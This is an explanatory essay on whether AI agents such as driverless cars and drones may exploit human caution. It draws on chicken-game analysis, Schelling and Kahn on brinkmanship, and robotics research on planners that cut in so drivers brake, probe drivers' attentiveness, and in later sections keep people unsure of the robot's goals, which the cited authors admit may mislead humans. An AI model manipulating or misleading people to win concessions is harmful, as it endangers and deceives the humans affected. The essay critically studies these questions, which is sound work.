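# Should AI agents be allowed to exploit the caution of the humans around them?

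## How an assertive party gains from a cautious one

Two cars approach each other on a road where parked vans leave room for only one at a time. If one driver waits, that driver loses a few seconds and the other goes straight through. If neither waits, they collide. Game theorists call this kind of conflict a game of chicken. Each party does best by pressing on while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken".

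A buyer and a seller who both need a deal but hold out for a better price are in the same position as two drivers who both refuse to yield, except that they risk a collapsed sale instead of a crash. The party that yields makes a concession, which may be time, space, priority or money. Increasingly, one of the two parties is a machine, such as a driverless car at a junction or a program that negotiates for a company. Its designers can make it assertive, or it can become so through training. "Assertive" here means ready to press on in a conflict, on the expectation that the other party will yield, and doesn't imply breaking a rule. Such a machine tends to win concessions from the people most anxious to avoid a crash or a collapsed sale, and people disagree about whether this should be allowed.

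### The game in numbers

Suppose a robot drives one of the two cars and a human drives the other. For each outcome, the table lists the robot's payoff and then the human's. A payoff is a number for how good or bad the outcome is for that driver.

| | Human yields | Human presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot yields** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Robot presses** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Going first is worth 1, waiting while the other goes is worth −1, and a crash is worth −10 to each of them. A real crash would be far worse than −10, but small numbers keep the arithmetic easy to check.

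A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the other party does. If the human yields, the robot's best response is to press, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. If the human presses, the robot's best response is to yield, because it then gets −1 instead of −10. The same holds for the human. There are therefore two equilibria, or pairs of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, the robot presses and the human yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either party would do better by pressing. The payoffs in the table don't determine which equilibrium will occur.

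There is also a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each party chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. Let q be the human's chance of pressing. Pressing gives the robot +1 with probability 1 − q and −10 with probability q, for an average of 1 − 11q. Yielding gives it 0 or −1 with the same probabilities, for an average of −q. The two are equal when 1 − 11q = −q, so q is one tenth. By symmetry the robot also presses 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of their meetings. Over a hundred meetings, the chance of at least one crash is 63%. Each party averages −0.1 per meeting, a little worse than the 0 that both would average if they tossed a coin for who goes first.

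### When only the human has more to lose

Suppose the human's loss from a crash rises from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes. Perhaps the human's car is flimsier, there is a child in the back, or the driver is more afraid of collisions. One would expect the human to press less often and the robot more often.

The mixed equilibrium gives the opposite result. In it, each party presses just often enough that the other does equally well on average by pressing or yielding. The robot's payoffs have not changed, so the human still presses 10% of the time. If the robot presses with probability p, the human now averages 1 − 101p by pressing and −p by yielding. These are equal when p is 0.01, so the robot presses 1% of the time.

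| In the mixed equilibrium | Crash costs the human 10 | Crash costs the human 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human presses | 10% | 10% |
| Robot presses | 10% | 1% |
| They crash | 1% | 0.1% |
| Human's average payoff | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Robot's average payoff | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In this game, each party presses ahead with a probability of one divided by the other party's loss from a crash. The more frightened human ends up better off than before, and takes the gap from a yielding robot in 9.9% of meetings, while the robot takes it from a yielding human in 0.9%.

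The algebra is correct, but it poorly describes what pressure does to a cautious person. In a mixed equilibrium, each party does equally well whether it presses or yields, so neither benefits from choosing the equilibrium odds. The equilibrium is also unstable. If the human comes to believe that the robot presses 2% of the time instead of 1%, pressing averages −1.02 for the human and yielding −0.02. The human should then always yield, and a robot that learns of this should always press. If the human's estimate is slightly too low instead, the human should always press and the robot should always yield. The mixture can last in a single population whose members cannot tell which role they are in, but a human and a robot can tell, so small errors lead them towards one of these one-sided outcomes.

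In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a test, called risk dominance, for which of those two outcomes is more likely. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies the amounts each party would lose by departing from it alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Cabrales, García-Fontes and Motta (1997), in *Risk dominance selects the leader*, set out the formula for games of the chicken type and tested it on students in a laboratory.

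If the robot presses and the human yields, the robot would lose 1 by yielding instead (from 1 to 0), and the human would lose 99 by pressing instead (from −1 to −100). The product of these losses is 99. If the human presses and the robot yields, the human would lose 1 by yielding instead and the robot would lose 9 by pressing instead, so the product is 9. Risk dominance selects the outcome with the larger product, in which the cautious human yields. If a crash were as bad for the human as for the robot, both products would be 9 and risk dominance would select neither outcome.

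The multiplication is easier to understand in terms of how confident each party must be before pressing. The robot should press if it is more than 90% sure that the human will yield, while the human should press only if more than 99% sure that the robot will. Two strangers with no idea what to expect would therefore both yield. But as each sees the other yielding, the robot reaches its threshold long before the human does, and once it starts to press, the human does best to keep yielding. Across all the pairs of expectations the two might hold, "robot presses, human yields" is the pair of best responses for 9.9% and the opposite outcome for 0.9%, which is again eleven to one, this time in the robot's favour. As Cabrales and colleagues explain, the risk-dominant equilibrium is always the one with the larger share, and in models where people learn by trial and occasional error, they spend most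 of their time there because only a larger shock can dislodge them.

Their experiment partly supports the idea. Students in Barcelona played one of six versions of the game, ranging from perfectly equal to very unequal, for 25 or 30 rounds, with a new anonymous opponent each round. The favoured player took the lead more often than the other, and this effect grew as the payoffs became more unequal. But in every version except the most unequal, the disadvantaged players chose the leader's action more than 40% of the time, perhaps to punish the favoured players or to teach them to back down. Play had not fully settled even by the end. In one session with strongly unequal payoffs, it drifted towards the disadvantaged player leading, and the same students carried that pattern into their next game, although the experimenters had reassigned the roles. The players differed in the profits of their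 imaginary firms, not in their fear of a crash, so the results apply to roads only by analogy. Still, people in the weaker position seem to resist more than the formula alone would suggest.

Risk dominance also assumes that each party knows roughly how bad a crash would be for the other, and that no rule or custom has already decided who goes first. Either assumption can fail. But applying risk dominance does not require anyone to weigh a human's pain against a robot's repair bill, because multiplying all the human's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten and leaves the comparison unchanged. The figure of 100 means only that this human finds a crash a hundred times as bad as a wait. For a driver rushing to a hospital, the payoff might be 10 for going first and −10 for waiting, but still −100 for a crash. Both products are then 90, so risk dominance favors neither the driver nor the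 robot.

### Moving first and making threats believable

So far, the two parties have chosen at the same moment. But real drivers edge forward, speed up or stare straight ahead, and any of these can settle early who goes first.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of how an assertive party gains from a cautious one. It considers bargains in which both sides would accept any of a range of deals, but more for one means less for the other. One example is two dynamite trucks that meet on a road too narrow for both. Strength and skill do not reliably decide such cases, but a party can gain an advantage by visibly and irreversibly giving up its freedom to retreat. Suppose a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A seller who learns of the bet can take $16,000 or lose the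 sale. A truck driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible likewise gains an advantage, provided that the other driver notices. The other driver then has what Schelling, borrowing from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to prevent the crash.

Game theorists model the situation as a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to an action first and the other responds to it. One solves it from the end. If the robot leads and presses, the human chooses between −1 and −100, and yields. If the robot leads and yields, the human presses. So the robot does best to press, and gets +1. (In a variant called Sequential Chicken the parties close in step by step and choose again at each step.)

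Announcing a threat is weaker than committing to it, because a threat is credible only if the other party has reason to believe it will be carried out. Schelling distinguishes threats to do what one would want to do anyway, such as fighting back if attacked, from threats to do what one would not want to do when the time came, such as bumping a car that refuses to give way. The robot's threat to press regardless is of the second kind. If the human presses anyway, the robot would rather take −1 than −10, and a human who knows this can call its bluff. To be believed, the threatening party has to change its own incentives. It can stake its reputation, or hand the decision to an agent who will not bear the consequences. Schelling suggests in a footnote that the right of way might go to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured, since that driver no longer has any reason to avoid an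 accident. The second driver could not do the same, because no company would sell the policy.

Moving first also works between equals. If a crash has a payoff of −10 for both parties, whoever leads still gets the gap, and a cautious human who managed to lead would beat the robot. But caution lowers the risk a party can accept in trying to lead. If the follower might miss the signal and drive on, pressing first is worthwhile for the robot as long as the chance of that is below about 18%, while for the human it must be below about 2%.

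A smaller threat is also enough to make a more cautious human yield. A human whose crash cost is 10 should yield only if the chance that the robot will press ahead is above 10%. At a crash cost of 100, anything above 1% is enough, so the robot doesn't need to make a collision likely. This is brinkmanship, which Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, describe as creating a risk of catastrophe large enough to deter the adversary and small enough to be acceptable to oneself. They argue that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, their example, both sides lost control of the risk they had created.

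In *On Escalation*, which The New York Review of Books quoted at length in 1965, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn treats escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and compares it to the game of chicken. If either side desperately wants a settlement without any risk of harm, Kahn writes, "it is likely to get a very bad bargain." In another passage, reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he describes the "rationality of irrationality", by which a party can gain by acting irrationally or merely by leading others to expect that it will.

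Neither Schelling nor Kahn thought such tactics safe. Schelling imagines two bargainers who negotiate by post, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. The offers are incompatible, so there is no sale. If two drivers heading for each other both commit at the same moment, they crash. A commitment also gives no leverage until the other party sees it, so a car that will not stop for a pedestrian who is looking at a phone is merely dangerous. Kahn warned that if governments keep playing chicken, the gains start to look more real to them than the danger, and the chance that war eventually comes "may be very high".

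### What counts as exploiting caution

One party exploits another's caution when it wins a concession because the other fears the bad outcome more, or would suffer more from it, and not because its own claim is better. A rough test is whether the other party would still have conceded if both had been equally afraid.

A car that insists on its own turn usually passes this test. If it has priority at a junction and a nervous driver waits for it, it takes only what a bold driver would also owe it. Following a shared convention usually passes too. Where custom lets the first to arrive go first, timid and bold people alike follow it, and everyone sometimes goes first. Such conventions are very useful in chicken because, like the coin toss, they settle which of the two one-sided outcomes occurs without either side having to frighten the other.

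An agent may exploit people's caution without deceiving them. Schelling notes that "fooling" someone in a bargain can mean two different things. A buyer can lie about facts such as his income. Or he can resolve to pay no more than sixteen for a house that both sides know is worth twenty to him, and if the seller gives in, it is hard to say that anyone lied. Similarly, a robot that flashed a false brake-failure warning would be deceiving people, but one that really will not stop, and makes this plain, is being honest and may still be exploiting their caution.

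The test is hard to apply when one party gains by committing first. If two drivers are equally frightened, the one who commits first wins only because of timing. But a party commits more readily when a failed commitment would do it little harm, and then its head start comes partly from the other's greater fear. Many real cases will mix timing and fear in this way. The definition also leaves open whether exploiting caution is wrong, which depends on which moral theory of exploitation one accepts.

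### Why a machine may play differently

Human drivers exploit each other's caution every day. A machine could do it more effectively, for reasons that Schelling's essay partly anticipates.

A human driver who refuses to yield could be hurt or killed. A machine faces no such danger, and it gives a crash only as much weight as its designers specified or its training produced. Passengers add some human risk, but an empty delivery vehicle has nobody aboard to be hurt. This affects credibility as well as the payoffs, because a machine that gives little weight to a crash isn't bluffing when it threatens to keep going. Schelling remarks that a shrewd negotiator may find it hard to look as obstinate as a truly obstinate person, and that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

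Drivers who meet at a junction usually know nothing about each other, but when a company copies the same driving policy into thousands of cars, the policy acquires a reputation. People who have met one of the cars know what to expect from the rest. Schelling points out that a union that bargains with many employers can say convincingly that giving way to one would weaken its position with the others, while an employer with a single plant has no such argument. A human driver facing a fleet is in the same position as that employer. Small risks also add up across a fleet. If one conflict in a thousand ends in a crash, a given driver may never have one, but a fleet that meets ten thousand such conflicts a day would average ten crashes a day.

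Finally, a machine acts on behalf of an owner, and Schelling observes that an agent can be a stronger bargainer than the person it represents, either because its instructions are hard to change on the spot or because it has incentives of its own. A passenger in a driverless car might be willing to wait for a pedestrian but have no way to make the car wait. The owner benefits from the time saved across the whole fleet, while the people frightened by the cars are outside it.

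A robot's owner can also fear a crash more than the human does. If one bad crash could bring lawsuits and take every car off the road, the owner might set the robot's loss from a crash at 1,000, against the human's 100. The product is still 99 for the outcome in which the robot goes first, but it is now 999 for the one in which the human does. The robot is then the more cautious party, and anyone who knows this can go first.

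## A car that merges so that the driver behind brakes

In a theoretical game of chicken, the robot is given the value the human places on each outcome. A driverless car on a motorway has to estimate these values from how people drive. For years, most planners (the programs that choose a car's steering and speed) predicted the path of each nearby vehicle and kept out of it, without making this estimate. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, call the resulting behaviour "defensive and opaque". They propose a planner that predicts how other drivers will react to the car and uses those reactions.

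Suppose the car is moving into a lane where a person is driving. A planner that treats the person's vehicle as a moving obstacle predicts that it will hold its speed, so the car drops back and merges behind. The new planner predicts that the person will brake for a car that cuts in, so the car merges in front. Sadigh and colleagues show the two manoeuvres side by side on a poster about the work. Merging in front is an example of influence, which here means robot behaviour chosen because it gets a person to act in a way that helps the robot's task.

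### Planning around the driver's response

Let x stand for the present positions, headings and speeds of both vehicles. Let r be the car's plan, meaning its steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and let h be the driver's plan over the same period. R(x, r, h) is the car's reward, a number for how well things go by the car's standards, and H(x, r, h) is the driver's. The planner solves one problem inside another:

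B(x, r) = the h that maximises H(x, r, h)

chosen plan = the r that maximises R(x, r, B(x, r))

The first line predicts the driver's best response, B, to any plan the car might adopt. The second picks the plan that is best for the car, given that response. The car carries out only the first step of that plan, then repeats the calculation from the new positions.

Checking every possible plan would take far too long, so the program starts with one plan and keeps improving it by small changes. For that it has to know how the car's reward changes when r changes slightly:

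dR/dr = ∂R/∂r + (∂R/∂h)(∂B/∂r)

The first term is the direct effect, such as the time the car saves by merging sooner. The second is the effect through the driver's response. A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle omits the second term. To find ∂B/∂r, the program uses the fact that at the driver's best response, no small change in h would improve H. When r changes slightly, h must change to keep that true, which gives ∂B/∂r = −(∂²H/∂h²)⁻¹(∂²H/∂h∂r).

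Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the driver's reward H from recorded driving, by working backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which describes the method more fully, defines H as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars. The method assumes that drivers choose a plan with a probability proportional to exp(H), and finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on fixed routes.

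The calculation represents a driver's caution as the weight on closeness to other cars. In a toy version, a merge takes m units out of the gap in front of a driver, who restores g units by braking. The driver incurs a penalty of g² for braking and k(m − g)² for the remaining closeness, where k measures caution. The driver's best response is g = km/(1 + k), which restores half of the lost gap if k is 1 and three quarters if k is 3. The merging car's score rises by 1 for each unit it takes and falls by (m − g)² for the remaining closeness. If the car expects no reaction, its best choice is to take 0.5 units, whoever is behind. If it predicts the reaction, it takes 2 units from the driver with k = 1 and 8 from the driver with k = 3. The car takes more from cautious drivers because they reliably brake to restore more of the gap, even though no line of its program tells it to single them out.

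### Why the driver responds and does not bargain

Real drivers also try to influence the cars around them, for instance by closing a gap to keep someone out. Sadigh starts with a full game in which both parties do this and neither knows the other's reward, but drops it because solving such a game is too slow even in simplified worlds, it may have several equilibria with no way to choose between them, and people do not solve games while driving. For the planner, Sadigh instead assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as given and responds as well as they can. Sadigh also assumes that the driver can guess the plan correctly, since it covers only a short time, and concedes that this model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios".

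The simplification turns the encounter into a leader–follower game with the car as leader. In a game of chicken, the leader gets the gap, so part of the car's success in simulation follows from the assumption that the car chooses first and the driver responds.

The car's lead is also weaker than the formula suggests. Unlike Schelling's truck driver, the car can still back down, because it recalculates at every step and a growing risk of collision lowers its reward. Drivers who meet the same car repeatedly could learn this.

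### Manoeuvres that nobody scripted

The researchers tested whether the car could affect people in particular ways. In each test, they added a term for the effect they wanted to the car's reward and left the planner to find actions that would produce it.

To make a driver slow down, Sadigh and colleagues subtracted the square of the driver's speed from the car's reward, and the car moved into the driver's lane, just ahead. To make a driver change lanes, they rewarded the car for the driver's position to the left or right, and the car placed itself across two lanes so that only one side was open. When they wanted the driver to cross a junction first, the car backed up slightly. The researchers had specified these aims, but they had not programmed the manoeuvres or given the car any signals to use. They report that the car also merged in front of drivers when it had no instruction to slow anyone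 down, simply to reach its own goal faster.

In the junction case, the car gives the human priority. It backs away, which makes it safer for the driver to go, so going becomes the driver's best response. The nested formula can therefore lead the car to yield as well as to make the driver yield, depending on what R rewards.

Ten people, two women and eight men, then drove against the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. All had held a licence for at least two years. In the control condition, the car was rewarded only for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. The F and χ² figures below compare the difference between conditions with the ordinary variation in people's driving.

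| Effect the car aimed for | What the drivers did, compared with control | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left or right | Moved further to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses the junction first | Crossed first more often | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The drivers' behavior changed in the intended direction but did not match the model's predictions exactly. The small p-values come from repeated measurements of ten people, so they show a consistent effect within that group but are much weaker evidence about drivers in general. Since nobody can be hurt in a simulator, people may have braked out of habit or because they wanted to drive well, and the experiment cannot separate those motives from fear. The reported tests cover only what the drivers did, so they don't show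 whether the drivers minded.

### Testing how a driver reacts

The planner used one fixed H for everyone, although an aggressive driver might not brake for a merging car. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) therefore lets the car test a driver before relying on a reaction. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) combines the two methods.

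The car keeps a probability for each type of driver it might be facing. Each time the driver does something, the car multiplies each probability by the chance that a driver of that type would have done it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the driver seems equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that 80% of attentive drivers but only 20% of distracted ones would slow down if the car nudged towards their lane. If this driver slows down, the probability of "attentive" rises from 50% to 80%. If the car had stayed in its own lane, both types would have kept driving as before, and the car would have learned almost nothing.

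To make such tests worthwhile, the researchers also reward the car for the expected fall in entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. The car then looks for actions that different types of driver would react to differently. In simulation, it nudged into the next lane, braked in front of the driver, or inched into a junction.

In the thesis, eight drivers aged 21 to 26 either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car's estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The car identified both groups better when it actively tested drivers than when it only watched them. It also gave distracted drivers more room by returning to its lane, braking less sharply in front of them, or backing out of the junction.

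The researchers had modeled a distracted driver by lowering the weight that the attentive driver model gave to avoiding collisions. So the car was in effect estimating how readily a driver would act to prevent a crash, which also determines how far it can take advantage of them. Backing off from someone who isn't looking makes sense for safety, but it means that careful drivers have to wait at a junction where someone playing on a phone would be let through.

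A test can also help the person being tested. In another simulation, the car slowed and moved aside to test whether a driver alongside meant to merge. The driver completed the merge sooner, although the car was not rewarded for helping.

Probing also has risks. Sadigh reports that in the experiments, the basic reward, which traded safety against progress, sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the human's vehicle and led to collisions. Sadigh and colleagues say that further work is needed to find out how willing people are to be probed.

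### Putting a price on inconvenience

A reply came from the same research group two years after the first planner, with Anca Dragan as an author of both. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that cars which plan around people's responses had begun to cut drivers off and to inch forward at junctions in order to go first. They find this useful at times but would not want it all the time. Their remedy leaves the prediction of the driver's response alone and changes what the car is trying to achieve. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the car minimises:

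total cost = the car's own cost + λ × inconvenience

inconvenience = max(0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in the alternative)

The weight λ (lambda) can be zero or any positive number. At zero, the car is the selfish planner again. The "alternative" is the best the driver could have done in some other situation, such as one where the car was not on the road. Taking the maximum with zero means that the car gets no reward for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Subtracting the alternative also means that the car is not penalized for delays it did not cause. Such penalties could make it too cautious.

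In a simulation at a tenth of real size, the car and the driver both start at 0.85 metres per second in neighbouring lanes. With no weight on courtesy, the car cuts in with a small gap and the driver brakes. At an intermediate weight, the car leaves a larger gap and the driver no longer has to brake hard. At the highest weight shown, the gap is large enough for the driver to keep a steady speed. When both start at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerates and squeezes in ahead, while the courteous one slows down and merges behind. The old planner would have merged behind at either starting speed.

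The toy merge shows how the weight changes the treatment of cautious people. If the alternative is an empty road, the driver's inconvenience is km²/(1 + k), and the car takes the following amounts:

| Weight λ | Taken from the bolder driver (k = 1) | Taken from the more cautious driver (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 3.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

A small weight makes the car gentler with both drivers but still harder on the cautious one. At a weight of 0.75, the car takes the same amount from both drivers, and above that the cautious driver does slightly better. For this pair, 0.75 could be called the weight at which the car stops exploiting caution. For drivers with k = 1 and k = 2 that weight is 0.83, so no single weight is neutral between all drivers.

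### Who sets the weight

Sun and colleagues say that the weight "remains a meta-parameter that is difficult to set". They tried learning it from human drivers, using 153 lane changes that cameras had recorded on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They fitted one model with a courtesy term and one without to 100 of these, then compared both with the other 53. The model with the term came closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind.

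This is fair evidence that the term improves prediction, since extra flexibility alone would not guarantee a better fit to new cases. It is weaker evidence that the drivers were being courteous, because leaving more room for the car behind also makes a driver less likely to be hit by it.

The fitted courtesy weight was about 98,900, compared with 1 for getting close to the target lane. The features have different units, so we can learn little about how considerate the car is from the number alone. Unlike risk dominance, a courtesy weight also requires comparing the two parties' losses, because it sets how much of the car's delay is worth a given amount of someone else's braking.

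Sun and colleagues point out that even a perfect measurement of human courtesy would not settle what the weight should be, because we may not want cars to copy how people drive now. They suggest that designers might choose a higher weight than human drivers show, particularly when the car is empty. In practice the developer chooses, and its paying passengers gain from a low weight, while the drivers who have to brake are not its customers. Companies such as Waymo already face a version of this choice when they decide how assertively their cars drive. A regulator would struggle to prescribe a value for λ, because the effect of any value depends on the rest of the cost function. It could more easily limit something measurable, such as how hard a merging car may force others to brake.

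The choice of alternative matters as much as the weight λ. In one simulation, a human is turning right while the car approaches from the left. If the alternative is a road without the car, or a car that does all it can to help, the car inconveniences the human by going first, so a courteous car slows down. If the alternative is a car that keeps its speed, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the inconvenience is zero and the "courteous" car goes first. The alternative works like a rule about who has the better claim to the road, and if that rule is wrong, raising λ cannot correct it.

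Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience another. In another simulation, an obstruction forces the car to borrow the oncoming lane, where a human driver is approaching. If courtesy is weighted heavily enough, the car backs up and blocks the vehicle behind it so that the human can pass undisturbed. The researchers had programmed the car to be courteous only to that human, and they doubt that the manoeuvre would be practical on real roads.

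### Influence that benefits the whole road

The case for influence is stronger when people other than the car's passengers also benefit. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses the nested formula to fit more vehicles on a road. Driverless cars can follow one another closely in a line called a platoon, but a driverless car behind a human driver has to keep the normal distance. Much of the advantage is lost if driverless and human-driven cars are mixed at random.

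Suppose a car's length is 4, the normal gap is 30 and the gap within a platoon is 11, which are roughly realistic figures in metres. If half of the vehicles are driverless and their order is random, only a quarter of all vehicles are driverless cars behind other driverless cars, and each vehicle takes up 29.25 metres on average. If all the driverless cars form one platoon, the average falls to 24.5 metres, so the road holds 19% more vehicles. With these distances, the largest gain for any mix of vehicles is about 20%. With any distances, capacity can at most double in theory. Lazar and colleagues note that in a standard model of congestion, 20% more capacity halves the delay that congestion causes.

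To sort the traffic, driverless cars first move to their assigned lanes, and may merge into small gaps because the planner predicts that the drivers behind will slow down. A driverless car with a human driver behind it then slows down until the human changes lanes. Slowing down works through impatience more than fear, so it would not count as exploiting caution, though the merge might. In simulations with 20 vehicles on two lanes, the method achieved part of the possible gain. The simulated human drivers all had the reward function from the earlier work, and real people vary far more.

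A driver who is slowed down and moved aside may still benefit if the whole journey is quicker. This is a serious argument, because everyone on a congested road shares the extra capacity. But the calculation is a total of vehicles on a road, so it doesn't show whether each person gains more than they give up. On a quiet road, which doesn't need the extra capacity, the driver would lose time without getting a quicker journey in return.

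Driverless cars can also reduce congestion by taking longer routes themselves. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh's overview for the US National Academies, describes simulations in which some driverless cars do this to relieve a crowded route. Average travel time in the worst outcome with selfish routing was four times that in the best outcome with altruistic cars. Lower fares could compensate passengers who accept the detour, but a driver whom a car has pushed out of a lane has not agreed to it and receives no compensation.

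### What newer planners have kept and changed

Later planners have often kept the nested structure and replaced parts of it. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) still model the driver as choosing a best response, but they change how the car chooses its tests. It looks for the action that would most change its current belief about the driver, and it alternates five seconds of testing with five of watching.

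In Wang and colleagues' main example, a human who wants to drive at 25 metres per second is following a car that travels at 20. If the car only watches, it estimates after 50 seconds that the human wants to drive at 19.86, because the human has had no chance to go faster. If it tests the human, it estimates 23.56. This is above a cut-off of 23, so the car slows down to block the human, who moves into the faster lane where the car has found a wide gap. In a second example, the car merges first and then slows down to open a space for the human. Both examples are simulations, and Wang and colleagues present the influence as a service to the driver, who would otherwise have stayed in the slower lane.

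Other researchers study what people find natural instead of how to steer them towards an outcome. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a car that yields at junctions depending on what the other driver does, in a pattern drawn from data on how people settle unclear cases. In a virtual-reality simulator, drivers had better experiences with this car than with one that always yielded or one that never did.

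## Drivers who stop giving way once they know the car

The planners described so far treat every meeting with a driver as the first. But commuters may meet the same cars each morning, or at least the same driving policy, and someone who has braked for a merging car ten times knows more about it than a stranger does. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested whether a leader–follower planner keeps influencing people who meet it repeatedly.

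### Thirty-six meetings with one car

Participants met the automated car 12 times in each of three simulated settings, a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. Ten drove in a laboratory with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each meeting and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Both groups earned points for progress along the road and lost them for crashing.

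The car's reward was the negative of the human's speed, minus 10 points for a crash, so it gained only by slowing the other driver down. That is a strange goal for a car, though the researchers give the example of one meant to keep other drivers below the speed limit. The human lost 100 points for a crash, ten times as much as the car, which is the same imbalance as in the unequal game of chicken that this subject began with.

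The car got people to yield in the early meetings, but this effect wore off. The table compares each person's first and last meeting. Z and t measure the size of the change against the variation between people. The minus signs mean only that the first figure was lower than the last.

| Setting | Online: passed the car more often | In person: made more progress |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583 | t(9) = −2.4 |
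| Intersection | Z = −3.838 | t(9) = −3.1 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155 (not significant) | t(9) = −5.6 |
| All three | Z = −5.798 | t(29) = −5.952 |

Online users hardly ever yielded at the roundabout, even at first. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that these users thought they had the right of way. If so, a clear claim to go first protected people from the start, while elsewhere they had to learn to resist.

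People might also have made more progress because they got better at driving in the simulator. The researchers tried to prevent this by having participants practise without automated cars until they reached expert-level scores. That rules out clumsiness with the pedals, but practice on an empty road doesn't teach anyone to get past another vehicle, and no comparison group met an ordinary car 36 times. The online result is less open to this doubt because those users never steered anything. Their change must have come from what they expected the car to do or how they felt about a crash that cost only points.

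The two groups seem to have adapted differently. Online users came to ignore the car's manoeuvres, while the laboratory drivers anticipated them and steered around the car, for example by changing lanes and passing on the other side.

### Keeping the driver guessing

If drivers stop yielding because they can tell what the car will do, one remedy is to make the car harder to predict. The 2022 paper tries three ways of doing this. The simplest adds random noise to the car's actions, within limits meant to prevent crashes. Another rewards the car for producing situations unlike those in earlier encounters. The most effective, called belief entropy, rewards the car for leaving the human unsure of its goals, particularly whether avoiding a collision is one of them.

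The entropy is 1 bit if the human thinks the car is equally likely to care about a collision or not, and 0.08 bits if the human is 99% sure that it does. A small doubt is enough to make a cautious person yield, but this car earns a reward for creating a large one. The method is close to brinkmanship, although the car still loses reward if it crashes. It differs from honest assertiveness, in which a robot that will not stop makes this clear. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that robots "may mislead humans" to keep their influence.

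In a test of belief entropy, eleven participants walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a flying drone crossed their path. Each person met an ordinary leader–follower drone 25 times and a belief-entropy drone 25 times. The ordinary drone always backed away when the person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between backing away early and late.

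The ordinary drone spent much more time in reverse (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001) because people made it give way more. It also reversed for longer in the last eight meetings than in the first eight, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). The experiment therefore provides good evidence that people yield more to an unpredictable drone, but only weak evidence about whether unpredictability prevents a decline in yielding. Unlike the simulator, the experiment involved a real object near people's bodies, and some of their hesitation was presumably fear of being hit.

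### Planning for a driver who changes

Three years later the group, with some new members, replaced these separate fixes with a general method. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) begins by defining influence in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. A new robot policy is influential if it gives the robot a higher expected total reward than its starting policy and the human changes policy in response. For example, a car that used to stay in its lane and now merges ahead of a speeding driver meets the definition if the driver becomes more careful and the car's total reward rises.

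Because the total covers every meeting, a manoeuvre that works today but makes the driver stubborn for a month may not meet the definition. The definition does not depend on what the human gains or loses, so it applies equally to a car that makes room for a driver and to one that pushes in.

The method then models the driver in layers:

- The driver has a hidden strategy, z, such as driving defensively or aggressively, which determines what they do in a given situation.
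- The strategy changes in response to the car. A set of rules, φ, describes how, for example "slow down if the car merges, speed up otherwise".
- The rules can change too. After many merges, the same driver may start to accelerate in order to keep the car out.

The car can see where both vehicles are but not z or φ, so it keeps updating a probability for each possibility, like the planners that test drivers. It looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over all the remaining meetings, taking into account how those actions will affect the driver's future strategy and rules. Engineers call this a mixed-observability Markov decision process. It is "mixed" because the car observes only part of the situation, and "Markov" because the next situation depends only on the present one and the actions taken in it. An exact solution usually takes too long to compute, so the researchers used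 a program that approximates it.

To see what planning ahead changes, suppose that the car meets the same driver on 12 mornings. The driver follows a rule taken from one of the simulated drivers in the 2025 paper, and turns aggressive once the car has merged in front on more than three of the last six occasions. Failed attempts also count towards that total. The car scores 1 if it cuts in and the driver yields, −1 if it tries and the driver refuses, and 0 if it waits.

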